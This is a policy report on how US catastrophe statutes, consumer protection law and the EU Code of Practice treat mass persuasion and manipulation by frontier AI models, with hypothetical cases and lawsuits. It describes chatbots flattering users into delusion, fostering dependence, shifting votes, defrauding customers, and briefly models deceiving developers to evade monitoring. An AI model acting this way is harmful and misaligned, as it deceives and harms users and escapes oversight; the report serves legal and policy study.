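# Mass persuasion and manipulation by frontier AI models: catastrophic risk, consumer harm, or neither

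## What the two bodies of law cover, and what counts as manipulation

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the chatbots and assistants that run on them hold millions of conversations at once. In those conversations, a model can change what people believe and steer what they buy or how they vote, and people can come to depend on it. Advertisers and political campaigns have long tried to influence large numbers of people, but they could not hold a separate conversation with each person in a large part of a country's population and adjust to every reply.

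Two bodies of American law are the obvious candidates for covering harm from AI persuasion. A few states have recently passed laws on frontier models that impose duties concerning very large harms, and this report calls them catastrophe statutes. Consumer protection law is much older and applies to all kinds of businesses. There are roughly four views on where persuasion belongs. Some people would leave it to consumer protection and liability law. Others consider mass manipulation a severe risk of the model itself, to be handled alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A third group proposes separate rules that depend on the practice and on how many people it reaches. A fourth thinks the law should stay out of persuasion because regulating it comes too close to regulating speech.

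### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence, fair or unfair, that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he should borrow $20,000 to start a business. The assistant sets out the interest, the likely revenue and the failure rate of such businesses, and he decides against the loan. The assistant has persuaded him, and he has no reason to regret it.

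Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. For example, a man is considering a loan, and an AI assistant tells him every night that he has a rare gift and that people who hesitate never amount to anything. This brings him closer to signing without teaching him anything about the loan. Deception, which means causing false beliefs, is one form that manipulation can take. The assistant could deceive him by saying the interest rate is fixed when it is not. It could also deceive him using only true statements, by describing three borrowers who grew rich and leaving out forty who went bankrupt. The flattery may contain nothing that anyone could check and find false, so a rule against false statements would cover the lie about the interest rate but not the flattery.

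Dependence-inducing design means product choices that lead users to rely on a system, emotionally or in judgement, more than serves them. It need not involve persuading them of anything. An app that sends the man a message that sounds hurt whenever he stays away for a day may never push an opinion on him, yet he may end up unable to decide about the loan, or even dinner, without it. Whether someone relies on a system too much is a judgement that usage figures alone can't settle, since many people rely heavily on a calculator or a spouse and are better off for it.

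Coercion differs from manipulation because it changes a person's options and leaves their reasoning alone. If the assistant threatened to send the man's private messages to his wife unless he signed, he could think clearly and sign for a good reason. Nudging, a term from behavioural economics, means arranging a choice so that people tend one way while every option stays open and easy to choose, for example by ticking the smaller loan in advance. The border between nudging and manipulation is unclear, because many defaults work only when people fail to notice them, which seems close to bypassing reason. A workable test is whether the person, once told of the default, could easily undo it and would mostly not mind having met it. The man can easily untick a box, but the effects of months of flattery are harder to undo.

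These definitions all depend on what happens in the listener, and the same encouraging sentence may help one user think and make another less critical. They don't depend on what the model intends, which helps because it is unclear in what sense a model intends anything. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models uses a narrower term, "harmful manipulation", for strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

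### Consumer law and the catastrophe statutes

Consumer law in the United States mainly prohibits deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban and the states enforce their own. Disputes are usually over whether a business misled its customers or caused them harm they could not reasonably avoid. In November 2026, for example, California's attorney general accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

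The first catastrophe statute was California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. It is mainly a disclosure law. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Frontier developers of any size must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

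Nearly all of this depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. If a harm caused by persuasion falls outside that definition, SB 53 does not require a developer to assess it beforehand or report it afterwards. The harm may still be unlawful under another law.

The statutory text, which an online archive of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a test with several parts, and all of them must hold. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or deployment, will "materially contribute" to harm of a certain size. The size is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident". And in that incident the model must be doing one of the following:

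- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it (the text adds "theft by false pretense");
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

The three kinds of conduct listed in the statute describe how an incident of the required size must come about, so the conduct alone does not make a risk catastrophic. Summaries of the law sometimes blur this structure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, for example, lists the three kinds of conduct as alternatives to the thresholds for deaths and financial damage. On that reading, a chatbot that cheated a single pensioner without human supervision would count as a catastrophic risk.

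The causal part of the test is comparatively easy to meet. The model must contribute materially to the harm but need not be its only cause, which would help anyone trying to prove influence, where there is always more than one cause. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasted this with the then-current version of New York's bill, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

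SB 53 also has exclusions, and the one most relevant to persuasion covers public information. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that the public could already find, in a "substantially similar" form, without using a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The drafters presumably had weapons recipes in mind, but the exclusion applies to any information, including political arguments. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful federal influence campaign that used a frontier model could never be a catastrophic risk under the law, however many people it reached.

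Deception of users barely appears in the definitions. Apart from theft by false pretense, the only deceptive conduct they mention is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This can be a critical safety incident if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The statute's built-in review will not change this, because it does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

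New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used the term "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's text of the amending bill replaces the original test with California's definition of catastrophic risk, copied almost word for word.

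The remaining differences between the two laws are mostly in administration and enforcement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York allows 72 hours for reporting an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and that its penalties reach $3 million for a repeat violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee compliance. Two provisions in the New York State Senate text matter more for persuasion. The first excludes a fall in the value of equity from damage to property, so if a model spread invented rumours that knocked $5 billion off a company's market value, the loss would not count towards the threshold. The second adds the act's duties to those under other law without replacing any, so New York's consumer protection law is unchanged.

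### Whether federal law has displaced them

By early December 2026 no federal statute had overridden either law. The attempts to preempt state law, meaning to displace it with federal law, had come from the executive branch. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the FTC sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be impliedly preempted where it conflicts with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state law in this way (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Litigation over Colorado's act might have tested the federal position,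 but Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled.

Congress has come closer with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill proposed on 23 July 2026 to set uniform national standards for the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Transparency and incident reporting make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. One of the bill's backers, Representative Lori Trahan, has since called for a federal floor that would let more protective state laws stand. The bill also preserves generally applicable law, rules for companies that deploy AI, and protections for minors, according to Broadband Breakfast, so ordinary consumer law would survive even if the state catastrophe statutes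 did not.

The Senate's own draft bill would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the change could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state rules.

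### Four cases under SB 53

Invented cases make it easier to see where the California test stops, and the New York test gives the same results.

In Case A, a chatbot flatters one user for months until he believes he has made a great scientific discovery, and he loses his savings pursuing it.

In Case B, an assistant has 100 million users. One in ten asks it about a ballot measure, and each of those 10 million people becomes half a percentage point more likely to vote one way. The assistant tells them nothing false.

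In Case C, a company tunes a companion app (a chatbot that plays a friend or partner) to keep people coming back. Of its 50 million users, 50,000 (0.1%) become severely dependent on it.

In the fraud case, a criminal launches AI agents that run on a frontier model and lets them work unsupervised. The agents telephone bank customers, pose as the bank's security staff and talk the customers into transferring $1.2 billion.

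| | Size of harm | Single incident | Listed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Fails | Doubtful | Fails |
| Case B | Fails | Doubtful | Fails |
| Case C | Depends on "serious injury" | Doubtful | Fails |
| Fraud case | Passes | Arguable | Passes if no human meaningfully oversees the agents |

Case A is the plainest example of manipulation and the furthest from the threshold. A loss of $1 million would be only a thousandth of the property figure. If 60 users were seriously injured after the developer released one over-flattering update, and a court accepted the update as the single incident, the harm would be large enough. The case would still fail, because flattering someone into a delusion is not weapons assistance, a listed crime or an escape from control. Theft by false pretense does not fit either, because the chatbot took nothing from the man and he spent the money himself.

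In case B, a shift of half a percentage point among 10 million people would give one side an expected 50,000 or so extra votes. If all of them come from people who would otherwise have voted the other way, the margin moves by about 100,000, enough to decide a close contest. None of this is death, injury or loss of property. Even if the measure imposed a tax that cost businesses $3 billion, the loss would result from a lawful vote, and calling it property damage from an incident involving a model would be a strained reading. The list of crimes does not include election offences, and telling voters true things is not an offence anyway. The public-information exclusion might also apply, since most true claims about a ballot measure also appear in voter guides and newspapers. A lawyer could argue with some force that a conversation fitted to one voter's worries is not "substantially similar"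 to a voter guide, but case B already fails on size and conduct without the exclusion.

It is also unclear whether Case B involves manipulation, because the figure of 50,000 votes would be the same either way. If the assistant gave balanced answers and people changed their minds on the merits, this was ordinary persuasion on a very large scale. If it learned which true facts would frighten which users, "manipulation" is a better description.

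Case C comes closest to meeting SB 53's requirement on the number of people harmed, but the statute does not define "serious injury". If severe psychological dependence qualifies, 50,000 people is about a thousand times the required number. If only bodily injury qualifies, the case does not meet the requirement at all. The harm also may not count as a single incident, because each person became dependent separately over weeks or months. Under either reading of "serious injury", Case C falls outside the statute because it involves none of the listed conduct. The app is doing what its managers tuned it to do, and they presumably watch the retention figures, so it is neither unsupervised nor out of control. Making a product hard to leave is not one of the listed crimes. If the company only licenses a model that somebody else trained, SB 53's duties fall on the developer who trained it, not on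 the company.

High thresholds, a common complaint, are therefore only part of the reason the catastrophe statutes don't cover this kind of harm. All three cases would remain outside the statutes even if a legislature cut the figures to five injuries and $1 million, or if there were many more victims. To cover them, the legislature would have to add to the list of conduct by defining which kinds of influence are wrongful, which is harder to draft than a lower number.

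The fraud case shows that SB 53 covers some manipulation that criminal law already treats as theft. An AI agent deceives the bank customers into parting with their money, and a human who did the same would be guilty of theft by false pretense. The size of the fraud does not prevent it from being covered. An early draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, counted damage to "rights in money or property" and set the threshold for human harm at more than 100 people. By the committee's later analysis, that threshold had dropped to more than 50. The enacted text no longer mentions money, but it defines property as "tangible or intangible", which should include a bank balance.

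The fraud could still fail the test for two reasons. A court might treat 40,000 calls to 40,000 customers as one incident or as 40,000 incidents of about $30,000 each, depending on whether it looks at the operation or the individual thefts. The listed conduct must also occur without meaningful human oversight so, oddly, a gang that closely supervised its AI callers could take the same $1.2 billion without meeting the test. If the fraud does meet the test, the developer only has to address the risk in its published framework and report the incident when it happens. Neither duty compensates the customers. New York's version explicitly states that it creates no private right to sue, so they would have to seek compensation under other law.

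## The case for leaving it to consumer protection and liability law

Some people would leave nearly all harm from AI persuasion to ordinary consumer protection and liability law. Regulators and courts have dealt with manipulative sellers for about a century. They judge what has already happened to particular people, using documents and witnesses, so nobody has to forecast what a model might do to a population.

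Much of the law's appeal is its breadth. The catastrophe statutes miss Cases A to C mainly because their drafters listed the wrongful conduct in advance. Congress rejected that method when it created the FTC in 1914. Defining every unfair practice would be "an endless task", according to a congressional report quoted in the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness. Congress instead banned unfair methods of competition in general terms, extended the ban to unfair or deceptive practices in 1938, and left the agency and the courts to work out what it covered. The ban has no minimum number of deaths or computing threshold, and it also applies to companies that only license a model.

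In *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), comments filed with the FTC, the libertarian-leaning think tank TechFreedom similarly argued that Congress should write any rules and that the FTC should pursue "more subjective theories of harm" case by case. It added that the agency has very rarely litigated such theories. TechFreedom meant this as a reason for caution, but it is also a problem for the view that courts have already worked out how to handle manipulation, because a flattering chatbot tends to cause these subjective harms and there is little case law on them.

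### Deception

Under the FTC Act, deception and unfairness have separate tests. The FTC (1983) treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. Material means likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about a product. The FTC does not have to show that the practice actually misled anyone.

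This covers more than false statements. The assistant that described three rich borrowers and left out forty bankrupt ones could be deceptive without stating anything false, because the FTC judges the overall impression ("the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately"). A warning at the bottom of the screen that the assistant can make mistakes might not protect the company either, because the FTC says a routine disclaimer does not always cure a misleading message.

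Flattery is harder to fit in. The FTC generally does not act against obvious exaggeration, or against opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. It will act against an opinion the speaker does not honestly hold, but it is unclear what it would mean for a model to hold an opinion honestly. It will also act when the listener reasonably takes an opinion as a statement of fact, which is a more promising basis for covering flattery. A man who asks a chatbot whether his proof is correct, and is told it is a historic breakthrough, has some reason to treat the answer as an assessment.

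The reasonableness element protects companies from liability for the oddest misunderstandings. The FTC's example is the few people who might believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a seller targets a particular group, however, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react, so it judges the marketing of a supposed cure to terminally ill people by its effect on them. It is unclear how this applies to a chatbot that adapts to each user. A company could argue that it targeted the general public, who would not believe talk of rare gifts. A regulator could reply that a system that adjusts to one man's hopes for six months has targeted him. The regulator seems to have the better argument, but a court would have to stretch the rule to accept it.

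### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. Under the 1980 statement, whose three-part test Congress later wrote into the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. These limits followed a period in the 1970s when the agency alarmed Congress by using its unfairness power to legislate against what it saw as violations of public policy, as an official explained in a 2003 FTC speech.

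In a footnote to its 1980 statement, the FTC wrote that an injury may be substantial "if it does a small harm to a large number of people". This is the best answer to the common complaint that consumer law deals only with individuals, each with one bad purchase. Suppose a shopping assistant steers 10 million users to a phone plan that costs each of them $4 a month more than an equally good one. No customer would sue over $4, but together they lose $40 million a month. The FTC can treat this loss as one substantial injury from a single practice, without having to find a single incident.

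States can also add up small wrongs into a large penalty, as New Mexico did with Meta, the owner of Facebook. In September 2026 a jury there found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act about 43.9 million times by misleading users about privacy and other matters. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been nearly $219.5 billion. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the judge cut it to $25 billion in October, or about $570 per violation. Meta had argued that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. It plans to appeal.

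So the complaint about individuals misdescribes the law. Still, the size of the New Mexico penalty depended more on how the jury counted violations than on how much harm people suffered. Meta had asked for no more than $3.45 billion and the state for $35 billion to $40 billion. With a range that wide, a company would find it hard to know in advance what a manipulative product might cost it.

The footnote on small harms also covers only the kinds of harm that count. The FTC wrote that emotional impact and other subjective harm "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". It left room for extreme cases with clearly demonstrated tangible injury, and cited the ban on harassing late-night calls from debt collectors as a comparison. Lost money and unwarranted risks to health and safety do count. A loss of $4 each for ten million people is therefore a substantial injury, but making those people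 slightly lonelier, or slightly worse at making up their own minds, probably is not.

Under the rule about avoidable injury, the FTC relies on consumer choice only where choice works, so a user's ability to close a chat window does not necessarily protect an AI company. The FTC steps in when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free decisions. One of its examples, which is close to manipulation, is undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as seriously ill cancer patients who see advertisements for fraudulent cures. But the FTC admitted that undue influence in advertising is difficult to define, and it confined itself to substantial "coercive-like practices" and significant injury.

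### The European test

Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to. A practice distorts behaviour when it impairs a consumer's ability to make an informed decision enough to cause a transactional decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. Transactional decisions include whether to buy a product, on what terms, and whether to keep it. The directive also covers undue influence, where a trader exploits a position of power to pressure a consumer, and it makes allowance for people who are especially vulnerable because of their age, infirmity or credulity.

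The directive's test is easier for a victim of manipulation to meet than the American unfairness test, because a distorted decision is enough and nobody has to prove substantial injury. If a companion app makes a lonely user feel too guilty to cancel a $10 subscription, he has kept a product he would otherwise have dropped. But the directive is as limited as the FTC Act outside the marketplace, since both deal with what traders do to their customers.

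*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) treats consumer law as one of several European legal ways to address gradual harm, in which a chatbot worsens someone's mental state over months or years of seemingly insignificant conversations. Krook doubts that telling users they are talking to a machine would protect them, and cites evidence that such labels can increase their trust. If that is right, it is a problem for consumer regulators everywhere, who often choose disclosure as the remedy because it interferes least with the product.

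### Chatbots in court

The best-known chatbot cases concern suicides. Megan Garcia sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that its chatbots had fostered an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with him and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead in May 2025, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that companion platforms had settled five wrongful-death cases by August. A settlement pays a family sooner than a trial would, but it leaves no ruling on which design choices were unlawful.

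Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT, and many similar suits followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had filed a dozen complaints against the company before adding four more in October 2026, and that many of these are now in one coordinated proceeding in California. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes one of the new suits, over the death of a 15-year-old, as a negligence case. The plaintiff in a negligence suit has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, but doesn't have to show a false statement or a purchase. Causation is often the harder element to prove.

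State attorneys general have relied more on deception claims. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, Florida had already sued in June, and California followed in November. The October suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about a harmful product. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also cite some models' sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company works to manipulate users and make them dependent.

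On that main charge, the states have to prove that OpenAI called its product safe when it wasn't, not that flattering a user is unlawful. This makes the cases easier to bring, but it also lets a company avoid the charge by promising less. If a company disclosed that its AI companion was habit-forming and bad for users' judgement, it would have a decent defence to deception, and the states would have to rely on unfairness or negligence instead.

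Character.AI's bankruptcy exposed another weakness of liability law, which is that a company can run out of money. The company, which had more than 20 million monthly users according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), filed for protection from its creditors in October 2026. Several states had investigated it after the Garcia suit and found potential violations of consumer and privacy law. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale should deal with their concerns. They pointed out that the company had limited minors' access to some features voluntarily, so a buyer could lift the limits. In November the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) announced that an independent monitor would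 review the proposed sale of users' chats and personal data. The states therefore got a say in what happens to the product, but the threat of damages does little to deter a company that can no longer pay them, and its victims have to seek payment alongside the other creditors.

Federal enforcement has moved more slowly. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions and how they limit harm to children. It used a power that lets it study an industry without bringing a case, as Lennett (2025) explains in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. In October 2026 the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations that it had opened that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues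 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

### The social media trials

Social media is the best guide to jury verdicts on products that people find hard to put down. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

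K.G.M.'s lawyers built their case on design features such as autoplay. They had good reason to avoid content, because a federal law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Design and content are much harder to separate in a chatbot. Sycophancy looks like a design choice because it results from how a company trains its model, but users encounter it only in the chatbot's words, and whether those words are protected speech is itself disputed.

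The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook to the public, MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports. A judge added $567 million in August. This child-safety case is separate from the $25 billion privacy judgment.

The largest result was a settlement. In August, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland over harm to children, and within ten days the company settled with 52 attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay $12 billion, plus about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable terms. Meta must restrict teenagers' use at night, offer them a feed without personalised recommendations, estimate users' ages, and give an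 independent auditor access to its raw data.

Supporters of the liability approach can fairly count this as a success. The states changed the design of a product that millions of teenagers use, relying on general law and evidence of how the product had worked in practice. The critics whom Bansal and Hendrix interviewed objected that infinite scroll stays and that the public will probably never see the audit reports.

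A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, arguing that teenagers who run into a restriction on one app move to another. Meta has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is probably right, and users of companion apps could switch just as easily.

### Cases A, B and C under consumer law

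Consumer protection and liability law best fit Case A, the man who loses his savings on an imaginary discovery. He lost money, so there is no need to argue about whether emotional harm counts. If the company advertised its assistant as reliable, he or his state could challenge that claim as deceptive. He could also sue for negligence, and evidence that the company knew its model flattered people and released it anyway would help him.

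The company would argue that a reasonable person asks somebody else before spending everything he has. It might add that spending money on a laboratory is not a choice about the chatbot, so the flattery was not material. But he also chose to keep using and relying on the chatbot, which is conduct regarding a product. And months of encouragement fitted to his hopes look much like the cancer-cure claims the FTC had in mind. He could lose, but his claim fits within existing law.

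Case C, the companion app with 50,000 severely dependent users, partly fits. Dependence that makes someone lose a job or puts him in hospital is a tangible injury, but being unable to choose dinner without asking the app probably isn't. The app's benefits also count. If the other 49.95 million users each get $1 worth of pleasure a month from it, each of the 50,000 would have to suffer about $1,000 worth of harm a month before the harm outweighed the benefit.

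That calculation favors the company too much, because the FTC weighs the benefits of the specific practice it objects to, which here would be tuning the app to bring people back, not offering companion apps in general. If the ordinary users would get 95 cents' worth of pleasure from an untuned version, the tuning is worth only 5 cents to each of them, and about $50 of harm a month to each dependent user is enough to outweigh that benefit.

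Only the company's own experiments could supply the real figures, and litigation is a good way to get such internal material. Hendricks reports that in the privacy case, the New Mexico judge quoted a private email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that Facebook should let people change their privacy settings but "obviously don't encourage it". The K.G.M. verdict, if it survives the appeal, suggests that juries will treat compulsive use as a real harm. But K.G.M. was a child when her compulsive use began, and the Meta settlement concerns teenagers. An adult who knowingly chose an artificial companion would have a weaker case.

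Case B hardly fits consumer protection law. The assistant tells voters nothing false, and even a lie would not be material, because materiality concerns choices about products rather than votes. The FTC (2016) limited its policy on disguised advertising to commercial speech that it has authority to regulate, and an unpaid answer about a ballot measure is hard to describe that way. The case isn't covered by unfairness either, because a changed vote doesn't harm the voter's finances or health, so there are no small harms to add together under the footnote. Nor is a vote a transactional decision under European law.

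The $25 billion judgment against Meta penalised the company for what it had told its users, including a false promise that they controlled their data, so it is not a counterexample. The case arose from Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that harvested Facebook users' data to target advertisements in the 2016 election, as MPR News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) recounts. But the violations would have been the same if the advertisements had changed no votes. The judgment also came ten years after the election, too late to affect who won.

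Consumer law could reach some versions of Case B in the same indirect way. If the company had promised a neutral assistant and then tuned it to favour one side, the promise would be a false claim about the product, and people may well choose an assistant for its neutrality. If the company had promised nothing, or if the slant arose unintentionally during training, a regulator would have very little basis for acting.

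Defenders of this view can accept all of this and reply that votes should be left to election law. The FTC has no special knowledge of what makes an election fair, and few people would want presidential appointees to decide that an argument about a ballot measure was too persuasive. That division of labour is sensible in general, but election law mostly regulates campaigns, their funders and the advertisements they buy. In Case B, no campaign ordered the assistant's answers, nobody paid for them, and they contained no lies about when or where to vote. Unless legislators extend election law to cover such answers, leaving Case B to election law would in effect leave it unregulated.

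## The case for treating it as a severe risk of the model

Consumer law mostly deals with manipulation after it has happened, and it hardly covers the effect on votes. Some people therefore want developers to check models for manipulation before release, as they already do for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The European Union's rules for the most capable models include this approach. Google counts manipulation among the severe risks it tests for. OpenAI dropped persuasion from one list of severe risks and later added manipulation to another.

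One argument for treating manipulation as a severe risk of the model is that the ability carries over from one product to another. A model that can talk a lonely man into a loan can do it in a banking app, a companion app or a criminal's own software, so a regulator who acts against one product leaves the ability intact in the others. A single model can also reach far more people than a gifted swindler, who can work on perhaps a few dozen a year. If an assistant with 100 million users talks one in a thousand of them into a bad decision, the same flaw harms 100,000 people.

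Supporters also think the harm may be hard to undo. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people might be unable to stop persuasion once it was under way, "because you (and others) would be persuaded not to". The people affected may not seek a remedy, since someone who has been talked into a belief will often defend it.

If that is right, the developer has to act before release, when nobody else has the model. "You need to be tracking and evaluating risks long before they become problems," Mowshowitz writes. Courts and regulators usually see a model only after it is in use, and if the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall the copies.

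The claim that the ability belongs to the model is only partly true. Much of what makes a chatbot manipulative can be added later, through the app's memory of the user, the instructions its owner gives it, or the messages it sends when the user stays away. In Case C, the companion app with 50,000 severely dependent users, the company might have licensed an ordinary model and done the harmful tuning itself, so a test of the original model could have found very little. The argument fits Case B better, where an assistant shifts 10 million people's votes slightly and its answers may come almost directly from the model.

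### The EU Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, reproduced online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

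Harmful manipulation is the risk of enabling someone to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The drafters were especially concerned about influence that builds up over several exchanges and people cannot reasonably detect. They said harmful manipulation could damage democratic processes and fundamental rights.

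Unlike SB 53's test for catastrophic risk, this definition doesn't require deaths, a financial loss or a single incident. It also doesn't require anyone to buy anything or hear a false statement, so it avoids most of the obstacles that kept American law from covering Case B. Case B would fit the definition if the assistant played on each voter's fears, but not if it gave balanced answers.

A slant that arose during training is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether an unplanned distortion can be "strategic". But the word "enabling" means that a developer has to consider what a campaign could do with the model, even if no campaign has tried it. Case A, in which a man lost his savings on an imaginary discovery, doesn't meet the definition on its own because it involves one person rather than a large population. It would matter as a sign that the model was doing the same to many others.

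The Code also describes what makes a risk systemic. The risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Six other characteristics contribute: the risk grows with a model's abilities, grows with the number of people the model reaches, can develop quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, and allows a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm.

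The risk from manipulation clearly grows with a model's reach, and a small group could use one model to influence millions. It fits the speed criterion less well, since beliefs and habits tend to change over weeks or months. It also may not meet the essential requirement of being specific to the most advanced models, because a cheap older model might persuade nearly as well. Signatories must still assess manipulation, whatever their own view of these characteristics, because the drafters put it on the fixed list.

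Suppose a signatory is about to release the assistant in Case B. The signatory has to write out scenarios in which the harm could occur, such as a party using the model to talk to undecided voters one by one. It gathers outside evidence, which can include interviews and surveys about how models affect people, and tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. It then works out how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be as rough as "unlikely" and "high impact".

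Next, the company has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and the Code is stricter here. For each of the four named risks, the company must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but it may not do so for manipulation.

A company may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable with a margin of safety. Otherwise it must add safeguards, reassess the model, and withhold, restrict or withdraw it if necessary. Safeguards can include filtering the model's output, training it to refuse certain requests and opening access gradually. Before release, the company must send the European Commission's AI Office a report justifying its decision. After release, it must monitor the model and generally must give independent evaluators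 free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

This procedure was designed for a small group of companies. The chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI.

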